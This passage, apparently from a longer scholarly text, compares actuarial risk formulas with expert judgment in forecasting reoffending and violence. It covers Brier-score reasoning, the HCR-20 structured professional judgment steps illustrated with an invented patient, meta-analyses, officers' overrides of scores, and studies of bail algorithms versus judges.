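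Equal weights work because moderate changes in the weights barely change the ranking, as in the earlier example with three risk factors. If one score counts the first of two facts double and another counts the second double, the two scores have a correlation of 0.80 when the facts are unrelated. That correlation is 0.93 when the facts have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. Risk factors for reoffending are often correlated. Dawes and colleagues point out that past arrests and broken prison rules may both reflect poor impulse control.

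Fitted weights can still do better, as they clearly did in the study of neurosis and psychosis, which had 861 patients. Dawes recommends at least 15 or 20 cases for each fact before trusting fitted weights. In the 136 studies that Grove and Meehl summarised, weighted formulas did better than plain sums of raw scores. But in a raw sum, a fact with large numbers, such as age in years, swamps one with small numbers, such as convictions. Dawes avoided this problem. Newer work still uses crude weights. *Psychological AI*, an article on algorithms that borrow from human psychology, describes a rule for predicting who will miss a court date. The rule's makers select a few facts, fit the weights by regression and then round them.

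Researchers have tested whether a weighted sum loses something valuable, such as an expert's feel for how facts combine. They split experts' judgments into random error, a part that a weighted sum can reproduce, and a consistent remainder that presumably reflects intuition. Dawes and colleagues report that only the part a weighted sum can reproduce correlated with outcomes.

### Why the observed rate is the best forecast

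Consistency alone doesn't explain why a formula tends to win, because a rule that gave every left-handed prisoner a 90% risk would also be consistent. To explain what makes a formula's numbers good, Recht uses a standard argument from decision theory, which he traces to Abraham Wald in 1945.

Suppose N people each have a set of recorded facts and an outcome y, which is 1 if the person reoffends and 0 if not. A forecaster gives each person a probability p. A scoring rule S(p, y), fixed in advance, assigns a penalty to each forecast, and the forecaster with the lowest average penalty wins. Anyone who relies only on the recorded facts must give the same forecast to everyone whose facts are identical. So sort the people into groups with identical facts, and let n be the number in a group and q the share of them who reoffend. The average penalty is

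the sum over all groups of (n/N) × [q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)].

The forecast for one group does not affect the penalty for another, so the forecaster can minimise each bracket separately. Each bracket contains only p, q and the scoring rule, so under any given scoring rule the best forecast for a group depends only on its rate of reoffending.

The Brier score is a common choice. Its penalty is the squared error, (p − y)², and the bracket becomes

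q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot change the last term. The term before it is zero when p equals q, so the best forecast for the group is its observed rate.

Suppose ten prisoners have identical records and three will reoffend. A formula gives all ten a forecast of 0.3. Its penalty is 0.49 for each reoffender and 0.09 for each of the others, an average of 0.21. An expert interviews the ten and gives 0.5 to the five who worry her and 0.1 to the other five. Her forecasts also average 0.3, but her penalty depends on how many of the three reoffenders are among the five who worry her.

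| Reoffenders among the five she gave 0.5 | Her average penalty | Chance of this result if she guesses blindly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 8% |
| One | 0.29 | 42% |
| Two | 0.21 | 42% |
| Three | 0.13 | 8% |

If the interviews give her no useful information, her expected penalty is 0.25, which is 0.04 higher than the formula's. The difference is the variance of her guesses. Inconsistency therefore raises the expected penalty in this argument too, by an amount that grows with the square of the spread.

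Even when she puts two of the three reoffenders in the worrying group, she only ties with the formula. Her sorting is better than chance, since 40% of that group reoffend and 20% of the other, but her forecasts exaggerate the difference. Forecasts of 0.4 and 0.2 would have lowered her penalty to 0.20.

### What an expert who knows more could gain

The formula's penalty for these ten men cannot fall below 0.21, because it gives them all the same forecast. The expert can do better if her interviews help her tell them apart. Suppose she puts five men, including all three reoffenders, in the worrying group, and forecasts 0.6 for that group and 0 for the rest. Her penalty is then 0.12, and with perfect knowledge it would be zero. In general, when her forecasts average 0.3, her penalty is 0.21 + V − 2C, where V is the variance of the forecasts and C is their covariance with the outcomes. Varying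 the forecasts helps only if C is more than half of V, so she must know something beyond the record and not overstate it.

Comparing total accuracy won't show whether the expert knows something that isn't in the record, because her mistakes in weighing the recorded facts may hide it. To avoid this problem, Alur and colleagues devised a test that pairs people whose recorded facts are identical or nearly identical, then swaps the expert's two forecasts within each pair at random. The researchers repeat this many times and compare her real error with the errors after swapping. If her forecasts contain nothing beyond the record, the swaps should make no systematic difference. If her real error is smaller than nearly all the others, she was probably using information that the record lacks.

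They applied the test to emergency doctors who decide whether to admit patients with bleeding in the gut. A standard risk score with nine inputs was arguably more accurate than the doctors, but the test gave strong evidence that the doctors used information the score did not capture. An expert can thus be less accurate than a formula and still add useful information. In The Jerusalem Post, the economist Ashesh Rambachan describes the choice between people and algorithms as a trade-off between people's systematic mistakes about recorded facts and any useful private information they have.

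### Five conditions and a parole case

The argument for a formula depends on five assumptions: there are few possible outcomes, the relevant facts can be recorded, the formula and the clinician have the same information, the future resembles the past, and everyone accepts judging predictions by their average accuracy. The case of the 52-year-old Californian serving life for killing a shopkeeper meets some of these conditions better than others.

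A formula suits a yes-or-no question such as whether a court will convict a prisoner of a new crime within three years. His parole board also has to consider where he should live and what help he needs, and Meehl thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions like these. Predicting his risk is also different from deciding what to do about it. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), a set of notes by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, endorses Sonja Starr's point that the risk of reoffending under present conditions is not the same as how that risk would change with the sentence. A table of released prisoners may put his risk at 4% without showing whether two more years in prison would lower it.

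Most of his history is easy to record, including his age, his convictions and the rule he broke last year. The way he talks about the killing is harder to record, but an interviewer can rate it on a scale. Dawes and colleagues would even include in the formula how much an interviewer likes a person overall, and use the data to test whether it predicts anything. Recht adds that language models can now process detailed health records, so the range of usable facts is growing.

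The expert usually has more information than the formula. In the Pennsylvania parole study, the interviewers knew everything in the formula and had also met the prisoner. None of their ratings had a correlation above 0.06 with any measure of failure on parole, while a formula using three facts (type of offence, number of convictions and recent prison violations) had a correlation of 0.22. Among parolees convicted of new crimes, the interviewers' ratings of assaultive potential did have a correlation of 0.27 with the seriousness of the crime, but past heroin use, recorded as yes or no, had a correlation of 0.45. The comparison is a little unfair to the interviewers, because the parole board followed their advice and the men they thought worst mostly stayed in prison. But the board released about 85% of the men, so this probably accounts for only part of the gap.

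In other settings, a person with extra information can predict better than a formula. In one hospital study, a doctor who had examined critically ill patients forecast their outcomes better than a scoring system called APACHE-II. This doesn't show that the doctor combined facts better, because the formula might have been more accurate if it had used the same facts, and a later version of the system did outperform doctors' judgment. If the Californian tells a psychologist that he plans to move in with his old partner in robbery, the board should want that information included on the form.

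A formula built on past cases may not fit a man who entered prison 24 years ago. Helmus and Thornton found that the same Static-99R score corresponded to significantly different rates of sexual reoffending in different samples. Recht notes that medical risk scores become ineffective within years but may stay unchanged for decades. Experts have the same problem because their experience also comes from past cases, and a formula is easier to update. Dawes and colleagues describe a study that forecast students' results at 82 law schools from their earlier grades and test scores. Weights that combined each school's own data with the average for all schools generally predicted results better than weights based on either alone. A state with few released lifers could combine its own rates with national ones in the same way.

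The hardest condition for a parole board to accept is being judged by average outcomes. Laqueur and Copus judged New York's board this way and conservatively estimated that it could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the arrest rate, overall or for violent felonies. By this standard, the alternative policy is plainly better. But average outcomes will not help a board member much if they have to explain a murder by someone the board released to the victim's family.

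### Whether the terms decide the result

Recht calls the contest between formulas and experts a rigged game because choosing a statistical measure of success largely ensures that a statistical method will win. He calls this effect "metrical determinism". The contest's conditions turn a person's situation into data a machine can process, and leave out anything a doctor or trial judge might value that the measure of success doesn't include. He also warns that experts who constantly defer to formulas may lose their skill.

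The terms of the comparison don't guarantee that a formula will win. The best forecast in Recht's derivation uses rates that nobody knows until afterwards, and a real instrument has to estimate them from data on other people. If it estimates them poorly, it can lose to a good expert. An expert who sees more than the record can also earn a better Brier score by using what she sees. Experts rarely do so, but this is an empirical finding and doesn't follow from the mathematics alone.

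Meehl proposed a test for experts who say that a case differs from those in the table, or that they are surer this time: count how often they are right when they say so. If an expert still does worse than the table on those occasions, a board should ignore him, but if he does better, it has a reason to listen. This is why Meehl's 1954 book ends with the line "always the actuary will have the final word." Recht disagrees because the effect on the person being judged matters more to that person than the average effect. That is a good reason to let a board consider more than risk when it decides, but a weaker reason to trust a forecast that nobody has checked. Recht himself asks how one could compare two decision-makers except by the body of their work.

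On a parole board, though, the selective labels problem would limit Meehl's count mostly to cases where the expert thought a man with a bad score was safe. Her predictions that men with good scores were dangerous would largely go untested, because those men would mostly stay in prison.

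## Structured professional judgment

In structured professional judgment (SPJ), the clinician rates every factor on a fixed list and then makes the final judgment herself, whereas Meehl would have relied on the actuarial prediction. SPJ's developers hoped to keep much of the rigor of an actuarial instrument without deciding the case by total score.

### Why scores were not enough

In the early 1990s, hospitals had two unsatisfactory methods of forecasting violence. Unaided clinicians used different standards and did only a little better than chance. Actuarial instruments were more accurate, but they relied mostly on static factors, so their scores gave staff almost no guidance on what to do with the patient. *The empirical evidence base for the use of the HCR-20* (Challinor, Ogundalu and colleagues, 2021) cites a description of such instruments as "prediction friendly" but not necessarily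 "treatment friendly".

A score also ignores any fact that isn't on its list, as Reed's Static-99R score would ignore a threat to attack someone.

SPJ tools resemble the practice guidelines common in medicine, which set out what a doctor should consider but leave the decision to the doctor. The best known is the HCR-20, which its developers released in 1993, revised in 1995 and 1997, and replaced with a much longer procedure, Version 3, in 2013. According to Simon Fraser University's *HCR-20 (Version 3)*, a page by one of the developers, Version 2 became the most commonly used violence risk instrument in the world. In Norway, forensic psychiatrists use Version 3 to tell judges who are considering preventive detention whether a defendant's risk of violence is low, moderate or high, according to the country's bar association (Advokatforeningen, 2026).

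### The seven steps with one patient

Lowe, an invented patient, is 34 and has schizophrenia. Four years ago he stopped taking his medication, began using amphetamines and became convinced that his neighbour was pumping gas through the wall. He complained to the police twice, then went next door and fractured the man's skull with a hammer. A court sent him to a secure hospital. He has been well for a year, and his doctors must decide whether he can move to a hostel in town.

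The assessor first gathers information by reading the hospital and police records, interviewing Lowe, and talking to his mother and the ward nurses.

In the second step, she rates whether each of 20 risk factors is present, partly present or absent. *Rating Sheet for Version 3 of the HCR-20* (Douglas, Hart and colleagues, 2013) lists the factors. Ten concern the person's history, five his recent problems, and five the problems he is likely to have in future. For the future problems, the assessor has to specify whether she assumes he will be inside an institution or outside. She assumes Lowe will live in the hostel.

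| Scale | Present | Partly present | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | Violence, employment problems, substance use, major mental disorder, poor response to treatment | Other antisocial behaviour, relationship problems | Personality disorder, traumatic experiences, violent attitudes |
| Clinical (recent) | None | Lack of insight | Violent thoughts or intent, symptoms, instability, poor response to treatment |
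| Risk management (future) | Living situation | Lack of personal support, poor response to treatment, stress or poor coping | Problems with professional services and plans |

She can leave a factor unrated if she lacks the information, and each scale has a line for "other considerations", where she can add factors specific to Lowe. Some hospitals divide this work among several people. Beazley (2017) describes services where a psychologist rates the historical factors, a keyworker the clinical ones and a psychiatrist the future ones, before someone combines their ratings. This spreads the work fairly, but the person who has to explain the violence may know only part of the case first-hand.

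The third step, which Version 2 did not have, is to rate how relevant each factor is to this person's violence. A factor can be relevant because it is likely to contribute to violence or because it would make violence harder to prevent. Lowe's employment problems are present but not very relevant, since he was out of work for six years without hurting anyone. His illness and his habit of giving up treatment are highly relevant. So is his living situation, because the hostel has thin walls and he will again hear a stranger in the next room.

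The fourth step is formulation, an explanation of why the person was violent. In *Formulation of Violence Risk Using Evidence-Based Assessments*, Hart and Logan (2011) set out a method that treats violence as a decision, even if a hasty or badly informed one. They assume that a violent person has thought of violence, expected some benefit from it, accepted the possible bad consequences and judged it feasible. Risk factors can work in three ways. Motivators increase the expected benefit, disinhibitors make the bad consequences seem less serious, and destabilisers disturb a person's control over his decisions. Lowe's motive was his belief that an attack would stop the gas. The amphetamines made him care less about the consequences, and his psychosis disrupted his thinking generally.

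The assessor should also consider whether a grudge mattered more than Lowe's delusion, for example if he and his neighbour had quarrelled about noise for years before he fell ill. In that case, medication would reduce the risk to his next neighbour less than the doctors hope.

The fifth step is to write scenarios, short accounts of violence that Lowe might plausibly commit. Hart and Logan suggest starting with a repeat of the last offence, then imagining a milder version, a worse one, and one in which the violence takes a different form. In the repeat scenario, Lowe stops taking his tablets, hears noises through the hostel wall and attacks the man in the next room. In the milder one, he bangs on the man's door and threatens him. In the worst, he kills someone. In the last, he attacks his mother because she has told the hospital that he isn't taking his medication. For each scenario, the assessor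 describes how severe the violence would probably be, how soon and how often it might happen, and how likely it is. She discards any that don't fit the facts. Three to five scenarios are usually enough.

The sixth step is a management plan based on the scenarios. Hart and Logan divide these plans into treatment, monitoring, supervision and victim safety. Lowe's doctors could replace his tablets with a monthly injection, so that a nurse would know at once if he missed a dose. They could test him for amphetamines, ask hostel staff to report any complaint about gas or noise, and make his stay there conditional on treatment. His mother needs a number to call, and the staff should not tell Lowe what she reports.

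In the seventh step, the assessor gives a summary rating of low, moderate or high for each of three risks: future violence, serious physical harm and imminent violence. She might rate Lowe moderate for future violence, high for serious physical harm, because he used a hammer last time, and low for imminent violence, because he is well. She also sets a date for the next assessment.

The rating for future violence is also called "case prioritization" on the form. In a sister tool for sexual violence, Hart and Logan explain that a moderate rating means preventing violence would take an above-average level of effort. This describes how much work a patient needs and does not translate into a probability.

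### Where the assessor has discretion

The assessor must consider every factor on the list, even if it seems unimportant to her. This is the main restriction on her judgment, and it addresses one of the worst faults of unaided assessors, who tended to fixate on the offence and the diagnosis. She has some discretion in rating each factor and far more in judging its relevance, formulating the case and developing scenarios, where two careful people could reach different conclusions.

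The assessor may not add up the ratings. According to Challinor and colleagues, the developers wrote in the manual for Version 2 that adding up a patient's risk factors and applying fixed cut-offs has little clinical value. Version 3 repeats the ban. Under the Static-99R manual, by contrast, scorers may not use their judgment to adjust the total.

Researchers do add the ratings up, counting 2 for present and 1 for partly present. Lowe's total would be 18 out of 40. If he stopped his medication after moving to the hostel and his symptoms came back, his ratings for symptoms and recent response to treatment would each rise by two points and his rating for insight by one, giving a total of 23. Another patient's total could rise by the same five points because of problems unrelated to his violence. An assessor can treat Lowe's relapse as an emergency, but someone using only the totals would see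 the same increase for both men.

The argument against adding up risk factors is a good one if assessors can tell which factors matter most in a particular case. Research on other kinds of forecast gives some reason to doubt that they can. Equal weights predicted better than the judges' own weights in Dawes and Corrigan's examples, and experts' sense of how facts combine had no detectable relation to outcomes. The ban on adding up assumes that clinicians do better when they predict violence, so it is useful to compare their summary ratings with the totals they are told to ignore.

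### Summary ratings and totals

*Evaluation of a Model of Violence Risk Assessment Among Forensic Psychiatric Patients* compared summary risk ratings with total scores on the HCR-20 for 100 patients found not guilty because of a mental disorder who later left hospital. Researchers rated the patients from their files, then searched several kinds of records for violence in the community. The summary ratings predicted violence, with moderate to large effects. They also improved the prediction when the total score was already in the model, so the raters had apparently used information from the files that the total did not capture.

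Agreement between raters was only fair to good, with a weighted kappa of 0.61. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses; 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters were also researchers working from files, who neither saw the patients nor risked press criticism for their judgments.

A much larger review found similar results. *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*, a Palo Alto University article for forensic psychologists, describes Laura Guy's 2008 review of 113 SPJ studies. SPJ tools predicted about as well as actuarial instruments, particularly when researchers used the summary ratings instead of the totals.

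The summary rating is at a disadvantage when its AUC is compared with that of the total score. It has three levels, so many pairs of patients tie, and the AUC counts each tie as half a correct pair. A total between 0 and 40 produces far fewer ties. If the summary rating still matches the total, the assessor's judgment has probably made up for some of the lost detail.

Sexual offending is a partial exception, since scores built for the purpose did better than SPJ on average in Hanson and Morton-Bourgon's review.

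### SPJ tools against actuarial instruments

In 2011, Singh, Grann and Fazel pooled 68 studies with 25,980 people to compare nine instruments, some actuarial and some based on structured professional judgment. According to Palo Alto University, the two kinds predicted violence about equally well, and whether an instrument suited the population seemed to matter more than which kind it was.

Fazel, Singh and two colleagues followed this in 2012 with a review of 73 samples covering 24,827 people. Again, the kind of instrument made no significant difference. For tools designed to predict violence, the average positive predictive value was 0.41 and the negative predictive value was 0.91.

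The second figure is less reassuring when compared with a typical base rate. About 12% of patients who leave forensic hospitals are reconvicted of a violent offence within two years, so predicting that none of them will be would be right about 88% of the time. Not all the groups in the 2012 review were comparable to these patients, however.

*Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) covers only patients who, like Lowe, had been discharged from secure hospitals. It includes 50 studies of 36 tools, with 10,460 people in 12 countries. To limit bias, the researchers pooled only independent tests with at least 100 patients. The table gives their results for violent reoffending.

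| Tool | Studies | Pooled AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCR-20 Version 2, historical factors only | 3 | 0.72 | 0.65 to 0.79 |
| HCR-20 Version 2 | 9 | 0.69 | 0.65 to 0.72 |
| VRAG | 4 | 0.69 | 0.63 to 0.75 |
| Static-99 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.73 |

The HCR-20 and the VRAG have identical results. The Static-99 is at a disadvantage because it was designed for sexual offenders. The first row is less favorable to SPJ, because the ten historical factors alone did at least as well as all 20 factors together. The clinical and future factors are the ones staff can act on, but adding them did not visibly improve the ranking. The intervals overlap widely and the studies differ, so the historical factors alone may not really be better.

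One possible reason is that hospitals seldom discharge anyone with active symptoms, so clinical factors vary little between patients at discharge. Ratings of these factors also go out of date. Lowe's good health this month is weak evidence of his health in three years, whereas his history will be much the same. Repeated ratings might predict better than a single one at discharge.

Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of the 50 studies at high risk of bias, and only one study reported calibration. They advise hospitals not to use a tool when deciding how long to keep someone unless tests have shown it has high sensitivity. Nearly ten years after Version 3 of the HCR-20 came out, too few studies of it met their criteria for them to pool the results.

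Sweden's health technology agency, SBU, published another report in 2025 on whether risk assessment in psychiatry can predict violent crime in the community. The report's appendix, *Bilaga 2 Inkluderade systematiska översikter* (2025), describes the five systematic reviews it relied on and rates them all at low risk of bias. They include the review by Ogonah and colleagues and the meta-analysis by Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, which is the best direct comparison of tools with unaided judgment. For violence, SBU gives AUCs of 0.70 for structured assessments, 0.69 for actuarial instruments and 0.62 for unaided judgment.

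This supports both actuarial tools and structured professional judgment over unstructured judgment, but the meta-analysis was based on total scores, so it provides little evidence about the clinician's final risk judgment.

The evidence on women has improved. SBU's earlier report, *Psychiatric Risk Assessment Methods*, concluded that such methods beat chance for men but that evidence of reliable results for women was lacking. The 2025 appendix includes a review of the HCR-20 in 1,477 women, in which ratings correlated at 0.31 with violence, roughly equivalent to an AUC of 0.7. But Ogonah and colleagues found only two studies confined to women after discharge. Both were small, and the tools typically did worse for these women than for men.

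### Testing the total instead of the method

Most research on the HCR-20 tests its scores, although its manual tells clinicians not to use them. Challinor and colleagues examined 206 papers that had used the tool by June 2018. Of the 191 that used Version 2, 176 (92%) relied on scores, and only 40 used the final risk judgment in any form. Four of those 40 produced the judgment by adding up the ratings and dividing the totals into low, moderate and high.

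The newer version does no better. Challinor and colleagues counted how many of the 21 studies of Version 3 examined each step after information gathering.

| Step | Studies that examined it |
|---|---|
| Presence of risk factors | 18 |
| Relevance of risk factors | 4 |
| Formulation | 1 |
| Scenarios | 0 |
| Management plan | 0 |
| Summary risk ratings | 10 |

Nobody had tested the two steps that most distinguish the method from a score. Nor had anyone shown that the manual would help Lowe's assessor write better scenarios, or that her plan would keep his neighbours safer. Challinor and colleagues conclude that the research mainly supports the HCR-20 as an actuarial tool, although its developers meant it to replace such tools.

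That conclusion is a little harsh, because if the total score predicts violence, the factors on the list are worth considering. An assessor who considered 20 useless factors would reach a useless rating however well she reasoned. But the total cannot show whether her reasoning adds anything, and only a minority of studies could show that.

Only one of the 206 papers examined whether using the HCR-20 reduces violence. Henrik Belfrage, who co-wrote Version 3, and two colleagues introduced the tool on a wing of a maximum-security prison with 47 residents. They trained the staff, assessed the men and had teams draw up management strategies. Violent incidents fell from an average of 14 a year to 5, but the study had no comparison wing. Violence might have fallen anyway if the prison had introduced the tool after an unusually bad period, and the training alone could have made the staff more careful.

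Better tests are possible, such as the randomised trial of the Brøset Violence Checklist that Challinor and colleagues mention. The checklist has six items and forecasts short-term violence. It is actuarial, so an actuarial score can also be part of a plan to prevent violence.

### Prevention and false forecasts

Defenders of SPJ reply that its declared aim is to prevent violence, so a study of predictive accuracy can fail to measure its success. If a clinician foresees an attack and stops it, the prediction counts as an error, as it did in the old studies of unaided judgment.

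Preventing violence can greatly reduce an assessor's measured accuracy. Suppose she rates 100 patients high risk and 100 low risk. Without any special care, 40 of the first group and 10 of the second would be violent, which gives an AUC of 0.70. If the hospital acts on her ratings and prevents half of the violence in the high-risk group, only 20 of those patients are violent. The AUC then falls to 0.60, similar to that of an unaided clinician, even though her ratings have not changed.

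Hart and Logan add that a probability isn't much use to someone who has to act, because the same figure can describe cases that call for very different responses. A 10% chance of violence could mean that a deluded man may kill his family with an axe this week, or that at some time in the next ten years he may commit a single act, possibly minor, that fits the definition of violence.

They illustrate this with a real but disguised case. David Hackett, 37, had attacked two sex workers within five weeks and choked one of them until she lost consciousness. He had no earlier convictions. His Static-99 score was 3, in the moderate-low category. By the norms of the time, 12% of men with that score sexually reoffended within five years. The SPJ assessor rated Hackett's risk as moderate but was very worried about how severe the violence had been and how suddenly it had begun. The assessor could not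 decide whether Hackett used force to regain a sense of mastery when relationships went badly or was acting out violent sexual fantasies. The second explanation would make a killing more likely. The assessor therefore recommended further tests for a sexual disorder, treatment for drinking, and close supervision. The Static-99 score alone could not have led to any of these recommendations.

This stems from a disagreement about what makes an assessment evidence-based. Hart and Logan take the broad view that research need only inform the process, because the evidence will always have gaps that someone must fill by judgment. On the narrow view, research must support the specific procedure. The narrow view seems too strict for choosing treatment, because a hospital must do something for Lowe whether or not anyone has tested its plan. It is more persuasive for the rating itself, because he can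 lose his freedom as a result of it.

The appeal to prevention is also a limited defence. Staff can act on an actuarial score too, so successful care can make either method look inaccurate. In many studies, including the one of 100 released patients, researchers made the ratings afterwards, so the ratings could not have changed anyone's care. If the aim is prevention, the natural test is whether violence falls when hospitals adopt the tool. Belfrage's small study was the only one to try this. Challinor and colleagues ask for the same test because a tool for managing risk is in effect a treatment.

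The reply also fits hospitals better than courts. Lowe's doctors can revise his plan every month, but a judge deciding on preventive detention wants to know how dangerous the defendant will be if released. Norwegian courts give great weight to the psychiatrists' answer. *Violence Risk Assessment With the HCR-20V3 in Legal Contexts* notes that little intensive research has tested how well Version 3 predicts when courts use it for such decisions.

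## Overriding a score

Most actuarial instruments also let assessors override the score by changing the risk level it gives. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Lowenkamp, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) describes the override as an "escape hatch" from the score. Supporters of overrides argue that no fixed list of items can cover everything unusual about a person.

### The broken leg

The best argument for overriding a score comes from Meehl, who otherwise trusted formulas. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor broke his leg this morning and is in a cast. The formula has no item for broken legs because hardly anyone in its data had one. Any sensible person who knew about the leg would ignore the 90%.

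A disabling illness can do the same to a forecast of reoffending. A burglar whose score puts him in the high-risk group might later have a stroke that leaves him unable to walk. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) gives physical incapacity as a reason to lower a rating. The stroke would make another burglary very unlikely, but it would do much less to prevent telephone fraud, so whether the override is right depends on which offence the rating is meant to predict. A fact can also raise the risk, as Reed's threat to attack someone would.

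The cast is a good reason to override because anyone can verify it, it nearly settles the outcome, and the formula doesn't already account for it. Officers can easily miss the last condition. One who raises a man's risk level because his life is "chaotic" may be counting drug use and unemployment that the formula already includes. An override also makes more sense when the fact is rare, because researchers can add a common fact to the instrument and estimate its weight from the data.

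Changing the forecast for a group of people improves the Brier score only if their actual reoffending rate is closer to the new forecast than to the old one. If an instrument gives some men a 50% risk, an assessor might lower this to 2% because she believes they are incapacitated. If she is right about half of them, so that half reoffend at 2% and the rest at 50%, the group's rate is 26%. This is halfway between the two forecasts, so her overrides leave the score unchanged, and she must be right about more than half of the men to improve it. Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned that clinicians tend to see too many exceptions.

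### How officers use overrides

Most real overrides don't look like "broken leg" cases, in which an officer knows a rare, decisive fact that the score leaves out, because they are too common and nearly all raise the risk level. In *Betting Against the Odds*, Frechette and Lussier (2021) review earlier studies in which officers overrode the scores of 6.5% to 16.5% of adult offenders and 7% to 59% of young ones. In Ontario, Orton and her co-authors examined 40,539 people and found overrides in 15.4% of cases. Of these overrides, 94.1% raised the risk level.

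The type of offence seems to prompt many overrides. In one study that Frechette and Lussier cite, officers overrode the scores of about half the people convicted of sexual offences and raised the level in 98.8% of those cases. Lowenkamp and colleagues found a similar pattern among 259,571 people on federal supervision in the United States. Nearly all the overrides were upward, and they moved many people, especially those convicted of sexual offences, into the highest supervision levels.

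Officers also override a score more often when it is close to a cut-off. On the LS/CMI, 5 to 10 points is low risk and 11 to 19 is moderate. An officer who moves someone with 11 points down to low risk may be responding to the crudeness of the categories rather than to any new fact about that person.

These changes generally make the forecasts worse. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) found 21 studies of overrides on eight tools. In the studies that analysed overridden offenders separately, the AUC was 0.674 before the override (95% CI 0.638 to 0.711) and 0.593 after it (95% CI 0.540 to 0.646). Unaided judgment achieves about 0.593, so the officers lost most of the tool's advantage. Predictions also got worse in the federal and Ontario studies. Wormith received royalties from a related instrument, which gave him some interest in the score doing well, but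 the federal study reached the same conclusion with a different tool. The one favourable result that Frechette and Lussier mention is based on 19 overridden offenders.

Officers may sometimes override a score for reasons other than the likelihood of reoffending. Someone who has committed a sexual offence may be unlikely to do so again, but an officer may still want to watch him closely because a repeat could be so harmful. Frechette and Lussier studied 15,744 people in Quebec and concluded that overrides there arose from a perceived mismatch between the predicted risk and the way it would be managed. Such concerns may justify closer supervision, but overriding the score because of them makes the risk level less accurate. Closer supervision after an upward override could also prevent offences, making the override look mistaken, or bring more offences to light, making it look correct, so the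 direction of this bias is unclear.

### Bail judges at equal release rates

A judge can override a tool's recommendation because she tolerates more or less risk than its designers, or because she disagrees about who is risky. Only the second kind of override tests her forecasting skill. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) separates the two reasons by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate.

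Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases 800, of whom 128 miss a court date or are arrested again. Her misconduct rate is 16%. The algorithm would release the 800 defendants with the lowest scores. If 108 of them would misbehave, its rate is 13.5%, and the judge's discretion has raised the misconduct rate by 2.5 percentage points. A judge who wants to release more people than the algorithm's designers do, but agrees with its ranking, would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm if it released the same share of defendants.

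The 800 people the algorithm would release include some the judge jailed, so no one observed how they would have behaved if released. This is the selective labels problem. Like Kleinberg's team, the researchers relied on the court's nearly random assignment of cases to judges. For a given cut-off on the risk score, they took everyone below it and plotted the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released against the share she released. They then extended the line through these points to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone below the cut-off were released. Repeating this at many cut-offs gave an estimate of the misconduct rate under the algorithm at every judge's release rate.

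The study covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm recommended jail for about 16% of defendants. Judges released more than half of the defendants it would have jailed and jailed 12% of those it would have released. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. After allowing for sampling error, the researchers estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and that 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release.

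The comparison with random choice is less secure. It relies on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would misbehave if the court released everyone, compared with 15.9% of those the judges actually released. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply a rate of only about 9% among the people they jailed, which is hard to believe given that judges jailed high scorers more often. The 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, and at the top of its 95% confidence interval the rate for jailed defendants would be about 20%. The comparison with the algorithm needs less guesswork, because at low cut-offs there was usually at least one judge who released everybody. When the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for the judges beyond that, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

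Judges might also have had other aims, such as preventing violence even if more defendants missed court. But the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crimes, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its harm to society.

### The judges who did better

About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm. A judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted her results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise, so this wasn't just luck. But the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to rank them reliably.

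The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar records. Experience, political party, a law degree and a past career as a prosecutor made no detectable difference to whether a judge was among the better ones. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be.

The better judges differed from the weaker ones in their use of facts the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues modeled each group's decisions using the facts the algorithm used. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so they were probably adding something useful. The weaker judges did worse than their model, much like the clinicians whose bootstrapped models outperformed them.

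The weaker judges gave too much weight to an address in another state, which is a weak predictor of risk, and too little to the aggravating factors that court staff had noted, such as a threat to the community. They also overreacted to unrelated events. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release, they jailed more low-risk people, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. The better judges were more likely to order drug treatment or counselling and less likely to set money bail. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and defendants' finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

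Most of this information came from a written report, not from meeting the defendant. Judges generally decided before the video hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. The study therefore shows that a few people can improve on a score by reading the file well, but it provides little evidence about what a long interview would add.

### Randomised trials of a bail tool

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a court starts giving judges an algorithm's recommendations, which comparing judges with the algorithm does not show. They studied the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. The PSA uses age and eight facts about criminal history to score a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation for cash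 bail or for release on a signature, with no deposit. The researchers randomly chose which cases reached the judge with the PSA attached.

Random assignment dealt with the selective labels problem here too. It made the two sets of cases alike, so each contained about the same share of people who would have behaved well without cash bail. If judges with the PSA released more of these people on a signature, they must have set needless cash bail for fewer of them. The researchers could therefore measure the difference in errors between the two groups without knowing the total in either.

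In interim data on 1,891 first arrests, the PSA did not significantly change the judges' error rates. They agreed with its recommendations about 75% of the time when they had it, up from 70% without it, but they set cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found hints that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores.

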